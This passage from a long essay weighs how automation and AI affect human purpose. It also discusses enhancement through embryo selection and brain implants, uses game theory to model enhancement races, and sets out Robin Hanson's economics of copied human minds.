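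None of their criteria requires anyone to be the best. Someone who runs a marathon in five hours does it by her own effort and choice, and it doesn't matter that a car could cover the distance in half an hour. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo did not diminish Lee's victories over other people. It did cause him to lose his rank, but very few people have ever held such a rank.

If AI could do their work better, doctors, engineers and scientists who value that work for what it does for others would lose more of their sense of purpose than people who value it mainly as a challenge. Suppose a researcher spends ten years finding a drug that AI could have found in an afternoon. She has worked as hard as she would have in a world without AI, but patients have gained nothing from her work, and if anyone waited for her, they got the drug ten years late.

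Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that Danaher and Nyholm's claim is ambiguous. It could mean only that automation will create some achievement gaps, which is hard to deny. It could also mean that automation will reduce the opportunities for meaningful achievement on balance, which is much harder to establish because automation also creates new things to achieve. If AI took over all paid work, the second claim would be true of the workplace almost by definition, but people would also have far more time to achieve things elsewhere.

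Writers close to the AI industry disagree about how hard the adjustment will be. The economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, who works at Anthropic, argue in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human* (2025) that even a very prosperous future will bring a crisis over what it means to be human, because children will grow up knowing that they are not the most intelligent beings around. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is less worried. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) argues that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to bother them much. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), also by Amodei, adds that society will have to separate self-worth from producing economic value and could handle this badly.

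Amodei's point fits how people treat their hobbies. Club players enjoy chess although a phone can beat any of them, and amateur carpenters make tables that they could buy for less, so a superior machine does not have to spoil an activity. But most of these people also have a job, a family or a pension they have earned, and a hobby they enjoy may not be enough to fill a life. The idle rich whom Keynes observed could have taken up any hobby they liked, yet he thought most of them had failed to use their leisure well.

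Larger projects might give people a greater sense of purpose. Ben Thompson suggests in Stratechery that cheap labour could let people once again construct buildings as intricate as the old cathedrals. Thousands of people could take part in such a project. Robots could finish it sooner, so its builders would have to care about the building for its own sake or as something they had made together.

### The purposes that survive in Deep Utopia

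Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. One is shallow redundancy, in which machines have taken over the jobs. Bostrom considers this relatively superficial and thinks a leisure culture could solve it by educating people for art, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life instead of employment.

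Deep redundancy means having no practical reason to do anything yourself. Tiny robots could exercise your muscles while you slept, and you could learn a language through brain editing instead of study. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that practical necessities hold a life together as an exoskeleton holds an insect together. He asks whether anything would still give our lives a shape if those necessities disappeared.

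His answer has five parts, which The Independent calls "five rings of defence". He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture drug addicts. He then adds rich experience, such as understanding a deep truth or seeing great beauty, and activities that are worthwhile in themselves. The last two parts, artificial purpose and ties to other people, are meant to give people a reason to make an effort.

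When human effort is no longer needed, people could create artificial purposes by adopting goals that rule out help from machines. Golf has a similar restriction, since a golfer wants to get the ball in the hole, but only by hitting it with a club. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that mountaineers already set themselves this kind of goal on Everest, where they regard taking a helicopter to the summit as cheating.

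Astral Codex Ten, however, argues that sport might not stay interesting. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift a year later. The gold medal might be decided by one athlete missing a training session for his mother's funeral. This would ruin the sport for spectators and champions, but it would matter less to ordinary participants, since most people who enter a marathon already know they will not win.

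It is harder to invent a goal that matters to someone else. One person could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which would give the friend a reason to climb, but Astral Codex Ten finds such arrangements gimmicky. Playing for a team that a whole town supports is a more natural version. Real danger could also raise the stakes, and Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the usual technology would not rescue people. But for the danger to be fully real, a climber who fell into a crevasse there, changed her mind and begged for help would have to be left to die for the sake of a game.

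Rituals avoid this problem, because a robot cannot fast on someone's behalf. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they could do it. But this solution works only if people continue to believe that the ritual or the promise matters. Astral Codex Ten suggests that vastly more intelligent people might work out which religion, if any, was true, and that worship without faith or mystery would feel like filing a tax return.

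These examples reflect a disagreement about what makes a life meaningful. As Hammerton describes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose effort is entirely redundant could not do that. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good, which they would have better opportunities to do than we have. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom neither defends his theory against its rivals nor explains how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

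The need for purpose may be partly a habit of our own culture. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. If so, people who grow up without having to do things out of practical necessity may not miss it, though the first generation to lose that necessity still might.

### Family and friends

Bostrom told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that relationships are among the sources of purpose most likely to survive. He thinks something valuable would be lost even if a robot replaced a parent so perfectly that nobody noticed, because the child's relationship with that particular person would have ended. Handmade gifts are similar, because a gift made by a machine would not be the giver's own work.

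A person receiving care may be better off with a machine. Suppose a robot is much better than a father at noticing when his daughter is ill. If he insists on doing everything himself in order to feel needed, her illnesses are more likely to be missed. He could instead let the robot monitor her health while he reads to her at bedtime, since it matters to her who reads. This leaves him a real role, though a smaller one than parents have now.

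Friendship also depends on what the other person wants. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, says that a friend still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but would rather talk to the AI than to some of her other friends. Those friends have already become less useful to her, and she may eventually prefer the AI to Greenberg too. But people can want to spend time together without being each other's best source of advice.

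### Virtual worlds or merging with machines

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the end of jobs because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they do not always notice. He is much more worried about automation in the rest of life, which could block achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention and manipulate them. It could also turn them into what he calls moral patients, who passively receive well-being instead of acting to change anything.

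He considers two options. People could merge with machines to stay relevant in the physical world, or turn to games and virtual worlds, which he prefers. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, he thinks virtual worlds would preserve human agency and let people with different ideals live in different utopias, while keeping a meaningful connection to the real world.

Danaher argues that living more in virtual worlds need not mean giving up on reality, because much of what we call real is already virtual and much of what we call virtual is real. A chess title, for example, exists only because people accept certain rules, yet winning one takes real skill. Friendships between players are also real, and a player whose team relies on her is useful to her teammates. Virtual worlds could therefore make up for some of people's lost usefulness, as well as the lost need for effort.

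Games would not give people any power over the machines that run them. Players could make decisions all day inside a game and still depend entirely on whoever supplied their food, income and electricity. In that respect they would be the moral patients Danaher fears people will become. They might also spend so little time on politics that they would notice too late if their government stopped protecting their income. Merging with machines might let people keep more control. Danaher accepts that it could delay human obsolescence, but he thinks its practical and ethical risks make it less attractive than it first appears.

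## Enhancing people to keep up with machines

People could also try to keep up with machines through enhancement, which means using drugs, genetic modification, implants or other technology to raise a healthy person's abilities above their natural level. Transhumanists think people should be free to use such technology to exceed human biological limits, and some expect it to keep people useful in an economy dominated by AI. For that to work, people would have to improve about as fast as AI does at the jobs they hope to keep. Most people, not only the rich, would also need access to the technology.

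### The case for merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he now advises Subsense, which wants to connect brains to computers with inhaled nanoparticles instead of surgery. Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink with a similar long-term aim of symbiosis between people and AI.

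Sam Altman made the best-known argument for merging with machines in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He uses the word loosely, so merging could mean plugging electrodes into people's brains or becoming very close friends with a chatbot. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because, he argues, two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Without a merge, he guesses, humans will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

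Altman mainly worries about conflict, and a link between brain and computer would not prevent it by itself. Business partners who talk all day can still want different things. The merge would prevent conflict only if the AI cared about the people joined to it, and an AI that cared about people would not need the link to avoid conflict with them.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts that everyone will soon direct the equivalent of a large company of AI workers, and that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with their output. Brain data might also give AI access to tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but cannot put into words. That could make skilled workers valuable for a while, but once the AI had learned what they knew, their employers could use the AI without them.

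### Drugs and embryo selection

Adults can already take drugs to improve their thinking, but the measured gains are small. A 2020 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil improved healthy adults' performance on cognitive tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that would be about 2 to 3 points while the drug lasts. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people stimulants or a placebo and asked them to pack a virtual knapsack with the most valuable items that would fit. People on the drugs worked harder but chose worse combinations. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that an extra year of school raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, and that gain seems to last.

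Embryo selection could have a larger effect. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) has several embryos tested, and a company adds up thousands of small genetic differences to predict each future child's IQ. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × e

where R² is the fraction of IQ differences in the population that the score explains, and e is how far the best of the embryos should lie above their average, in standard deviations. R² is halved because a couple's embryos differ genetically about half as much as strangers do. With ten embryos, e is 1.54.

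Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimates in 2014. Their estimates match what the formula gives for a score that explains half of all IQ differences, but no existing score explains that much. The table compares them with the formula's results for a score that explains 5%, about as much as scores explained in 2019.

| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom (2014) | Score explaining 5% |
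|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |

A 2019 study by Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting IVF embryos by their genetic scores for intelligence would realistically raise IQ by about 2.5 points. Even that gain may be hard to achieve, since many IVF cycles produce fewer than five usable embryos and some of those never lead to a birth. The scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people, because they partly reflect the effects of growing up in different families.

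Companies promise larger gains. In 2024 the Guardian reported that staff at Heliospect Genomics had claimed gains of more than six IQ points, and that the company offered to test 100 embryos for about $50,000. According to the formula, a six-point gain requires either about 100 embryos or a score that explains some 14% of IQ differences. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that one company charged about $6,000 for tests that included IQ predictions and another charged up to $50,000. Shai Carmi, one of the researchers behind the 2019 study, told the newspaper to expect an average gain of three or four points.

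Even the gains estimated in 2014 would come too late to keep pace with AI. A child conceived in 2026 will probably start work around 2048. If the world's compute doubles every two years, it will have grown about 2,000-fold by then. Shulman and Bostrom thought that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations might raise IQ by up to 65 points, but at 25 years a generation that would take more than a century. They also discussed growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which could shorten each round of selection to months, but the resulting child would still need about 20 years to grow up.

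### How much a brain can tell a computer

Brain-computer interfaces could help people who are already adults. Electrodes pick up the activity of neurons, and software turns it into commands, such as moving a cursor. Researchers measure the speed of an interface in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits are a choice among 1,024.

In 2017 a volunteer in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. After Neuralink's second human implant, Musk predicted that the company would beat the record "by orders of magnitude" in the years to come. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that by January 2026, 21 people were using Neuralink's implants, and several had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people achieve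 with a mouse. In October Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second. According to Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record", 2026), the company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, after which some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

The record has therefore roughly tripled in nine years, although the comparison is inexact because laboratories use different tasks. Computing power that doubles every two years grows about 23-fold in the same time.

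These devices have already done a great deal for people with paralysis. Vance, in *The Merge* (a magazine profile, not Altman's essay), says that Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, had spent eight years tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth before he got his implant. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports typing at 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a man with the nerve disease ALS has used another implant for two years to speak with 99% accuracy, and that he works full time. The implant gives him what transhumanists hope for, a way to stay in work, but it does so by restoring an ability that his colleagues already had.

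A healthy person may have much less to gain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but act on only about 10. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites a similar estimate for the words in speech, about 13 bits per second.

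A better brain-computer interface will not make people much faster if the limit is how quickly they decide what to do next. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that more electrodes make an interface more accurate and save the effort of moving a hand, but expects diminishing returns after that. He repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking remark that typing through a very advanced Neuralink implant might eventually be as fast as making a phone call. The hardware can already transmit information much faster than its users can supply it. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, report 20 times Zheng and Meister's figure for a device made by the company Paradromics, though in a preclinical benchmark, not with a person sending messages.

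Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute Zheng and Meister's figure. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. An interface might therefore let someone steer a robot arm with far more than 10 bits per second. This would greatly help a person who cannot move, but it would not earn much in an economy where robots can steer themselves. Jiang also leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that never reaches the hands or mouth. If it does, an implant that could read that stream would be worth much more.

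Sending skills into the brain looks harder still. Jiang points out that a pianist's brain activity is specific to her hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so copying the pattern into someone else would not make him a pianist. Stimulation might help him learn faster. Jiang does not consider whether an implant could supply facts or abstract knowledge directly.

Altman has co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to work on these problems. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI would help fund the company, which plans to combine biology, devices and AI to reach much higher bandwidth. The announcement gives no target data rate or product date. OpenAI expects AI to interpret what users intend from limited and noisy signals, which would help people even if they think no faster than they do now. A person who can send only 10 bits per second can still choose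 one of 1,024 plans drawn up by an AI every second.

### What the human half would add

Directing machines takes very little bandwidth, just as a chief executive needs little to direct a company. The harder problem for a worker merged with an AI is making better choices than the AI would make without her. Suppose an AI system alone settles 100 insurance claims an hour, and a worker with the same system in her head settles 102. She looks superhuman, but an employer who could rent the system by itself would pay her only for the additional two. If she slowed the system down to 97, he would rather use it without her.

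Evidence suggests that the second outcome is a real danger. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when the people were better at the task, but adding people usually made things worse when the AI was better. None of the participants had implants, but a faster connection would help only if slow communication had caused the losses, and it would not stop people from overruling good advice.

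Where people can still work separately from machines, as in Restrepo's model of wages under AGI, their pay rises in proportion to their own output, so they do not need to match the machines. But the cook whose wage fell by 80% when AI became five times better at cooking would have to cook five times as many meals to earn his old wage again. If six extra IQ points made him 6% more productive, his wage would rise from 20% of its old level to about 21%.

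A merged worker who owned her machine half could also receive the income it produced, perhaps a great deal. However, she would receive the same income from owning an identical machine in a data centre, without surgery. Merging of this kind is a way of owning capital, so it does not help people who cannot afford any.

Enhancement might even lower pay in work that customers value because a person does it. Fans would lose interest in a grandmaster with a chess engine implanted in his brain. Some patients might feel that a nurse who consults an implant before saying anything kind is not much different from a robot.

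### When ability is for sale

Korinek and Stiglitz consider what would happen if enhancement worked much better than it does today. Human intelligence now varies fairly little compared with the gap between humans and the next most intelligent species. If people could buy intelligence, the richest might become orders of magnitude more productive than everyone else. They would have a strong incentive to keep buying so that other rich people didn't overtake them. People who could not afford the latest technology would have to wait until it entered the public domain.

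The faster the technology improved, the further this wait would put people who couldn't afford the latest enhancements behind those who could. Suppose patents and secrecy keep each new enhancement expensive for 20 years. If the best version improves by 2% a year, it is always about 1.5 times as powerful as the free one. At 10% a year it is 6.7 times as powerful, and at 30% it is 190 times as powerful.

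Korinek and Stiglitz compare enhancement, which would improve the body, with healthcare, which maintains it. Some countries treat healthcare as a basic right, while others leave more of it to people's ability to pay. In the United States, the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor has widened in recent decades, partly because of unequal access and costly new treatments. The gap between countries is larger, and people in the richest can expect to live two thirds longer than people in the least developed. Societies could vary just as widely in how they treat enhancement.

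Korinek and Stiglitz think that if nobody intervened, the richest enhanced people would get so far ahead that they would in effect be a separate species. Everyone else would then compete with them for land and energy much as people would compete with independent AI in the Malthusian race.

Such a split requires money to buy a lot of ability, generation after generation. Suppose one family earns ten times as much as another. If every 1% of extra parental income raises a child's income by 0.5%, the children's incomes differ only about threefold. If it raises the child's income by 1.2%, the gap grows to 16-fold for the children and about 28-fold for the grandchildren. Embryo selection has far too small an effect to produce such a split. With a genetic score that explains 5% of IQ differences, a family that creates 100 embryos instead of ten gains only 2.3 more IQ points. An implant that improved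 every year, as phones do, would be more likely to produce one.

Bostrom also doubts that humanity would divide in two. His *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) predicts a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with people who have none. This seems likely if many enhancements are on sale at different prices. But if the most powerful ones depend on having the others first, early buyers would keep pulling ahead.

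Ordinary AI tools could narrow the gap without changing anyone's brain. Loury (2026) compares them to eyeglasses, which stopped poor eyesight from ruining careers without giving everyone perfect sight. Being clever will matter less if AI can replace high intelligence, but inequality will grow first if AI helps clever people most, as he expects for the near future. Under AGI, by definition, anyone who can rent AI can have any job done without being clever. Bought intelligence would then add little to the incomes of the rich, who would already be living on their capital.

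### The race as a game

People might buy enhancements even if doing so left them all worse off. Suppose Anna and Bob compete for the same opportunities, and each can buy an enhancement for 3. If only one of them has it, that person gains 5 and the other loses 5, for example because the enhanced person wins a better job. The enhancement also gives its owner a benefit b, whatever the other person does. Better health would make b positive, and bad side effects could make it negative. Anna's result comes first in each cell.

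| | Bob does not enhance | Bob enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Anna does not enhance | 0, 0 | −5, b + 2 |
| Anna enhances | b + 2, −5 | b − 3, b − 3 |

If Bob abstains, Anna gets b + 2 by enhancing and 0 by abstaining. If Bob enhances, she gets b − 3 by enhancing and −5 by abstaining. Either way, enhancing leaves her better off by b + 2, so she does it whenever b exceeds −2. Bob reasons the same way, and their advantages over each other cancel out. Both end up with b − 3, so if b is below 3, they are worse off than if neither had enhanced.

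With a benefit of 1, for instance, both buy the enhancement and each loses 2. With a benefit of −1, both still buy it even though the enhancement itself harms them, and each loses 4. Neither refuses alone, because that would mean losing 5. The race leaves them better off only if the benefit is above 3.

Lower prices do not remove the problem. If the enhancement costs 1 instead of 3, Anna and Bob are better off whenever the benefit is above 1. But they will now buy anything with a benefit above −4, including products they would have rejected at the old price because of the side effects.

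### Benefits that depend on rank and benefits that spread

A policy on enhancement therefore depends on how much of its value comes from getting ahead of other people. Height is almost purely positional. A tall man may have an advantage in dating or at work, but if everyone grew by ten centimetres, nobody would gain an advantage and everyone would need more food and bigger beds. Bostrom used height as an example in 2003 and argued that governments have no reason to promote such enhancements.

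The benefits of good health mostly don't depend on being healthier than other people. Someone who never gets arthritis is better off even if nobody else gets it either, and someone who resists infection also protects her neighbours. A better memory is partly a competitive advantage, because it could help a student take a university place from someone else, but it could also help her enjoy novels and remember her friends' birthdays.

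The benefits of discovery spread more widely than any of these. If an enhanced scientist finds a cure, patients benefit without being enhanced. In the game, suppose that b is 1 and that Anna's and Bob's enhancements each also give the other person 4 but shift nothing between them. Each would have to pay 3 for a private benefit of 1, so neither buys enhancement, although both would gain 2 if they both did. Without intervention, the market would then supply too little enhancement rather than too much.

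This is a good argument for enhancing scientists today, but AGI would weaken it, because a cleverer scientist would add little to the treatments patients receive if machines make the discoveries. People might still want sharper minds to understand what the machines have found, or to beat others at games such as bridge. The benefits to society would shrink, but people could still compete for status as before. Better health would keep its value because people have to be healthy themselves to benefit from it.

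### Objections and replies

Some critics object to enhancement even if everyone could have it. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), the political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that enhancement expresses a drive to master what we should accept as a gift. He thinks parents who choose their children's traits become less open to the child they happen to get. He also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity. Successful people have a reason to share with the less fortunate as long as they see their own talents as luck. If they came to see talent as something people buy, they might feel they owed nothing to anyone.

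This second fear matters in an economy where most people may depend on transfers. But an enhanced child did not choose her genes either. She was lucky to have parents who could pay, and that is at least as good a reason to share as being born clever by chance. Rich heirs today were also lucky in their parents, though, and many of them do not feel that their money is luck.

Francis Fukuyama's main worry is political equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argues that equal rights rest on a human nature that we all share despite our differences. If some people changed that nature in themselves, they might claim greater rights than people who had not. Bostrom replies that people already differ enormously in ability without having different rights, and that modern societies have extended rights to more and more groups. The philosopher Allen Buchanan adds that moral status may not come in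 degrees. On this view, anyone who can reason and be held responsible has full status, and becoming cleverer does not add to it.

Bostrom and Buchanan may well be correct about which rights people ought to have. But Fukuyama fears what powerful people would do, and they can ignore a good argument. Enhanced people who also controlled the machines would have little to lose by doing so.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* raises a more drastic objection to the merge, arguing that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of our species. The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them." Whether the extinction objection succeeds depends on what the merge involves. A person with an implant that controls a cursor is still human, but a being that is almost entirely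 software may not be, even if it began as a human.

Buchanan is more optimistic than Korinek and Stiglitz about access to enhancements. In *Better than Human* (2011), he points out that literacy, computers and mobile phones enhanced people's abilities, and that only a few people had them at first before they spread. Many such technologies are more useful when other people have them too, since a phone is useless if nobody else has one. He also expects governments to subsidise enhancements that make workers more productive, as they do with schools and vaccines.

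Phones became cheap because factories could make them by the billion. Embryo selection relies on doctors and laboratories, so its price may fall more slowly. The price of implants could fall quickly or slowly. Sacra reports Musk's forecast that a Neuralink implant could eventually cost $1,000 to $2,000, with surgery that takes ten minutes. Robots that did the work of surgeons could lower the cost of all these procedures.

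Buchanan's expectation about governments is the less certain of the two. Drago and Laine's doubts about who would fund schools after full automation also apply to enhancement, and voters would have to persuade the state to pay for it on other grounds.

### Bans, subsidies and equal access

The game shows when each policy would help. The table gives the results for Anna and Bob at two levels of benefit, assuming Bob cannot afford the enhancement without help. Equal access here means that both have it and each bears a cost of 3, directly or through taxes.

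| | Benefit of 1 | Benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only Anna can pay | 3, −5 | 6, −5 |
| Equal access | −2, −2 | 1, 1 |

When the benefit is 1, a ban is best for the pair. Equal access is fair but wasteful, because both pay for an advantage that neither gets. When the benefit is 4, equal access is best, and a ban denies each of them a gain of 1. Leaving enhancement to the market suits Anna in both cases, so that policy may be adopted if rich people have more influence over the law.

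Sport is the clearest case for a ban, since a drug that makes every runner faster gives nobody a better chance of winning. Korinek and Stiglitz note that sport strictly regulates performance-enhancing drugs, while other fields do not. Sports authorities can also test every competitor, but a government that banned embryo selection could not easily stop couples from going abroad for it. Competing countries also face the same temptation as Anna and Bob.

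Subsidies make the most sense for enhancements that help other people, such as resistance to infectious disease. A government could tax positional enhancements instead. With a benefit of 1, Anna and Bob would both abstain under any tax above 3. But the same product may protect one person's health and help another get promoted, so officials would have to guess how much of each effect they were taxing.

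Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane have proposed an international body to speed up the spread of valuable inventions. If necessary, it would let other manufacturers make an invention before the patent expires and compensate the patent's owner. That would shorten the 20-year wait that makes Korinek and Stiglitz's gap so large. It might also reduce the incentive to invent enhancements, though this would be no loss for those whose only benefit is an advantage over other people.

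Hyperdimensional would leave these choices to individuals. It regards merging as intensely personal and distrusts early regulation, but it also wants people to be free to refuse and doubts that markets alone would let them. In the game, a person who refuses while the other enhances loses 5, and a law protecting the right to refuse would not change that.

Reducing what people can take from one another would weaken the pressure to buy enhancements. If an enhancement let its buyer take only 1 from the other person instead of 5, because income no longer depended much on winning a job, Anna and Bob would buy it only when its benefit was above 2. A secure income for everyone could therefore help people who want to stay as they are more than a rule about implants would, at least where they are competing for money. It would help less where they are competing for admiration.

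## An economy of copied human minds

A brain emulation, or upload, is a software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as the original would. It goes much further than an implant because the whole person runs on a computer, as fast as the hardware allows and in as many copies as somebody will pay for. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out in detail what an economy of such minds, which he calls ems, would be like. In his account, copying drives wages down to roughly the cost of running a computer.

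### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If you asked it about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

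To build an emulation, researchers first record how neurons behave in a living brain. They then preserve the brain and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. They image the slices with an electron microscope and use AI to trace each neuron and its connections, called synapses. Finally, they write a computer model of the neurons and test it against the recordings, or connect it to a simulated body.

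The fruit fly has the largest brain that anyone has fully mapped. A map released in September 2026 covers about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which carries signals to and from the body (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 in the original map of a tiny worm and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

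A wiring map alone can explain a surprising amount of behaviour. In a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, every neuron had the same electrical properties, and the strength of each connection was its synapse count multiplied by a single constant (Mineault, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated neurons that make real flies start feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the model's behavioural accuracy as 91%.

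But matching a few behaviours does not show that the model works for the same reasons as a fly. Mineault says that "we have not uploaded flies", because the map leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Eon's fly also cannot form memories. This gap would matter much more in an emulated person, because mammals depend far more on learning than flies, whose brains are wired much alike. An emulated lawyer, for example, would need to remember her clients to be useful.

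Emulating a person is far beyond present methods. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and no map of any actual person's synapses. No one has recorded every signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. However, AI has already made tracing neurons much cheaper and may lower the cost further.

### What copying does to a wage

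*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the fact that a trained em can be copied with all her skills. A human lawyer takes more than 20 years to raise and train. If copying an em lawyer takes only minutes, the supply of labour becomes extremely elastic, meaning even a small profit on each worker brings in as many workers as employers want.

Suppose it costs $2,000 a year to rent, power and cool the hardware for one em, and contract lawyers earn $100,000. Somebody offers an em lawyer a loan to copy herself. After paying for her hardware, the copy would have $98,000 to repay the loan and live on. If the lawyer thinks such a life is worth living, she agrees. She might agree again when competition from her copies has lowered the wage to $50,000, and again at $10,000. If she refuses to go lower, a rival who would accept $3,000 for her own copies can take over the market. Hanson's argument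 requires only a few people willing to accept such low wages for their copies, provided they cannot conspire to keep wages up.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost, or $2,000 to $8,000 a year in the example. Running faster does not make an em's work cheaper, because the hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed. At 1,000 times human speed, her hardware costs $2 million a year, but she does 1,000 years' work in that time, so each year's work still costs $2,000.

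Wages could stay high for a while if hardware were scarce, but the ems would not get the money. If a lawyer's work were still worth $60,000 a year, owners of computers could charge an em lawyer nearly that much in rent. The rent would fall as factories built more computers, and legal work would become very cheap for customers. Differences in pay between professions would also shrink, because copying a brilliant lawyer costs no more than copying a janitor. Hanson expects employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors in response.

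A biological lawyer who needs $20,000 a year for food and housing cannot live on $8,000. In 1994, Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers because early ems (copied human minds) would lack good bodies. But he expects ems to eventually displace people from most jobs.

People who own capital could still be better off, because cheap labour makes land, factories and computers more productive. Someone who gets $60,000 from work and $40,000 from dividends could lose her whole wage and still have a higher income if her dividends rose to more than 2.5 times their current level. If she got $99,000 from work and $1,000 from dividends, they would have to rise to more than 100 times their current level. Hanson therefore advises people to diversify, for instance by selling a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. They would have to sell early, because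 buyers will pay little for wages that are about to collapse.

### A few hundred people, copied trillions of times

In *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Hanson told Klein (2016) that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and *The Age of Em* predicts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that each of these clans could have billions or trillions of members. Ems would live in a few dense, hot cities, mostly in virtual reality, and work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. The typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed. Most ems would be "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

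Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, whereas the world economy now takes about 15 years. Monthly doubling would multiply output about 4,000-fold in one year and 17 million-fold in two, and he expects the era to last only a year or two. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would experience each month as 83 years, so for them the economy would grow by only about 0.8% per year.

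He has two arguments for the monthly figure. First, a 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days. If making the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Second, farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones, so another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of one to four weeks.

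The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that hundreds of bottlenecks slow growth in practice, from zoning to natural resources. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before the earlier jumps. Caplan responded that monthly doubling means overcoming bottlenecks at an ever faster rate, and he thought one in a million would be a generous estimate of its chances even if ems arrived. His estimate seems overconfident, but two past jumps are very little evidence, and chip factories take years to build. The wage argument does not depend on monthly doubling, because copying could still push lawyers' pay down to the cost of hardware if the economy doubled every ten years.

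### Retirement among faster minds

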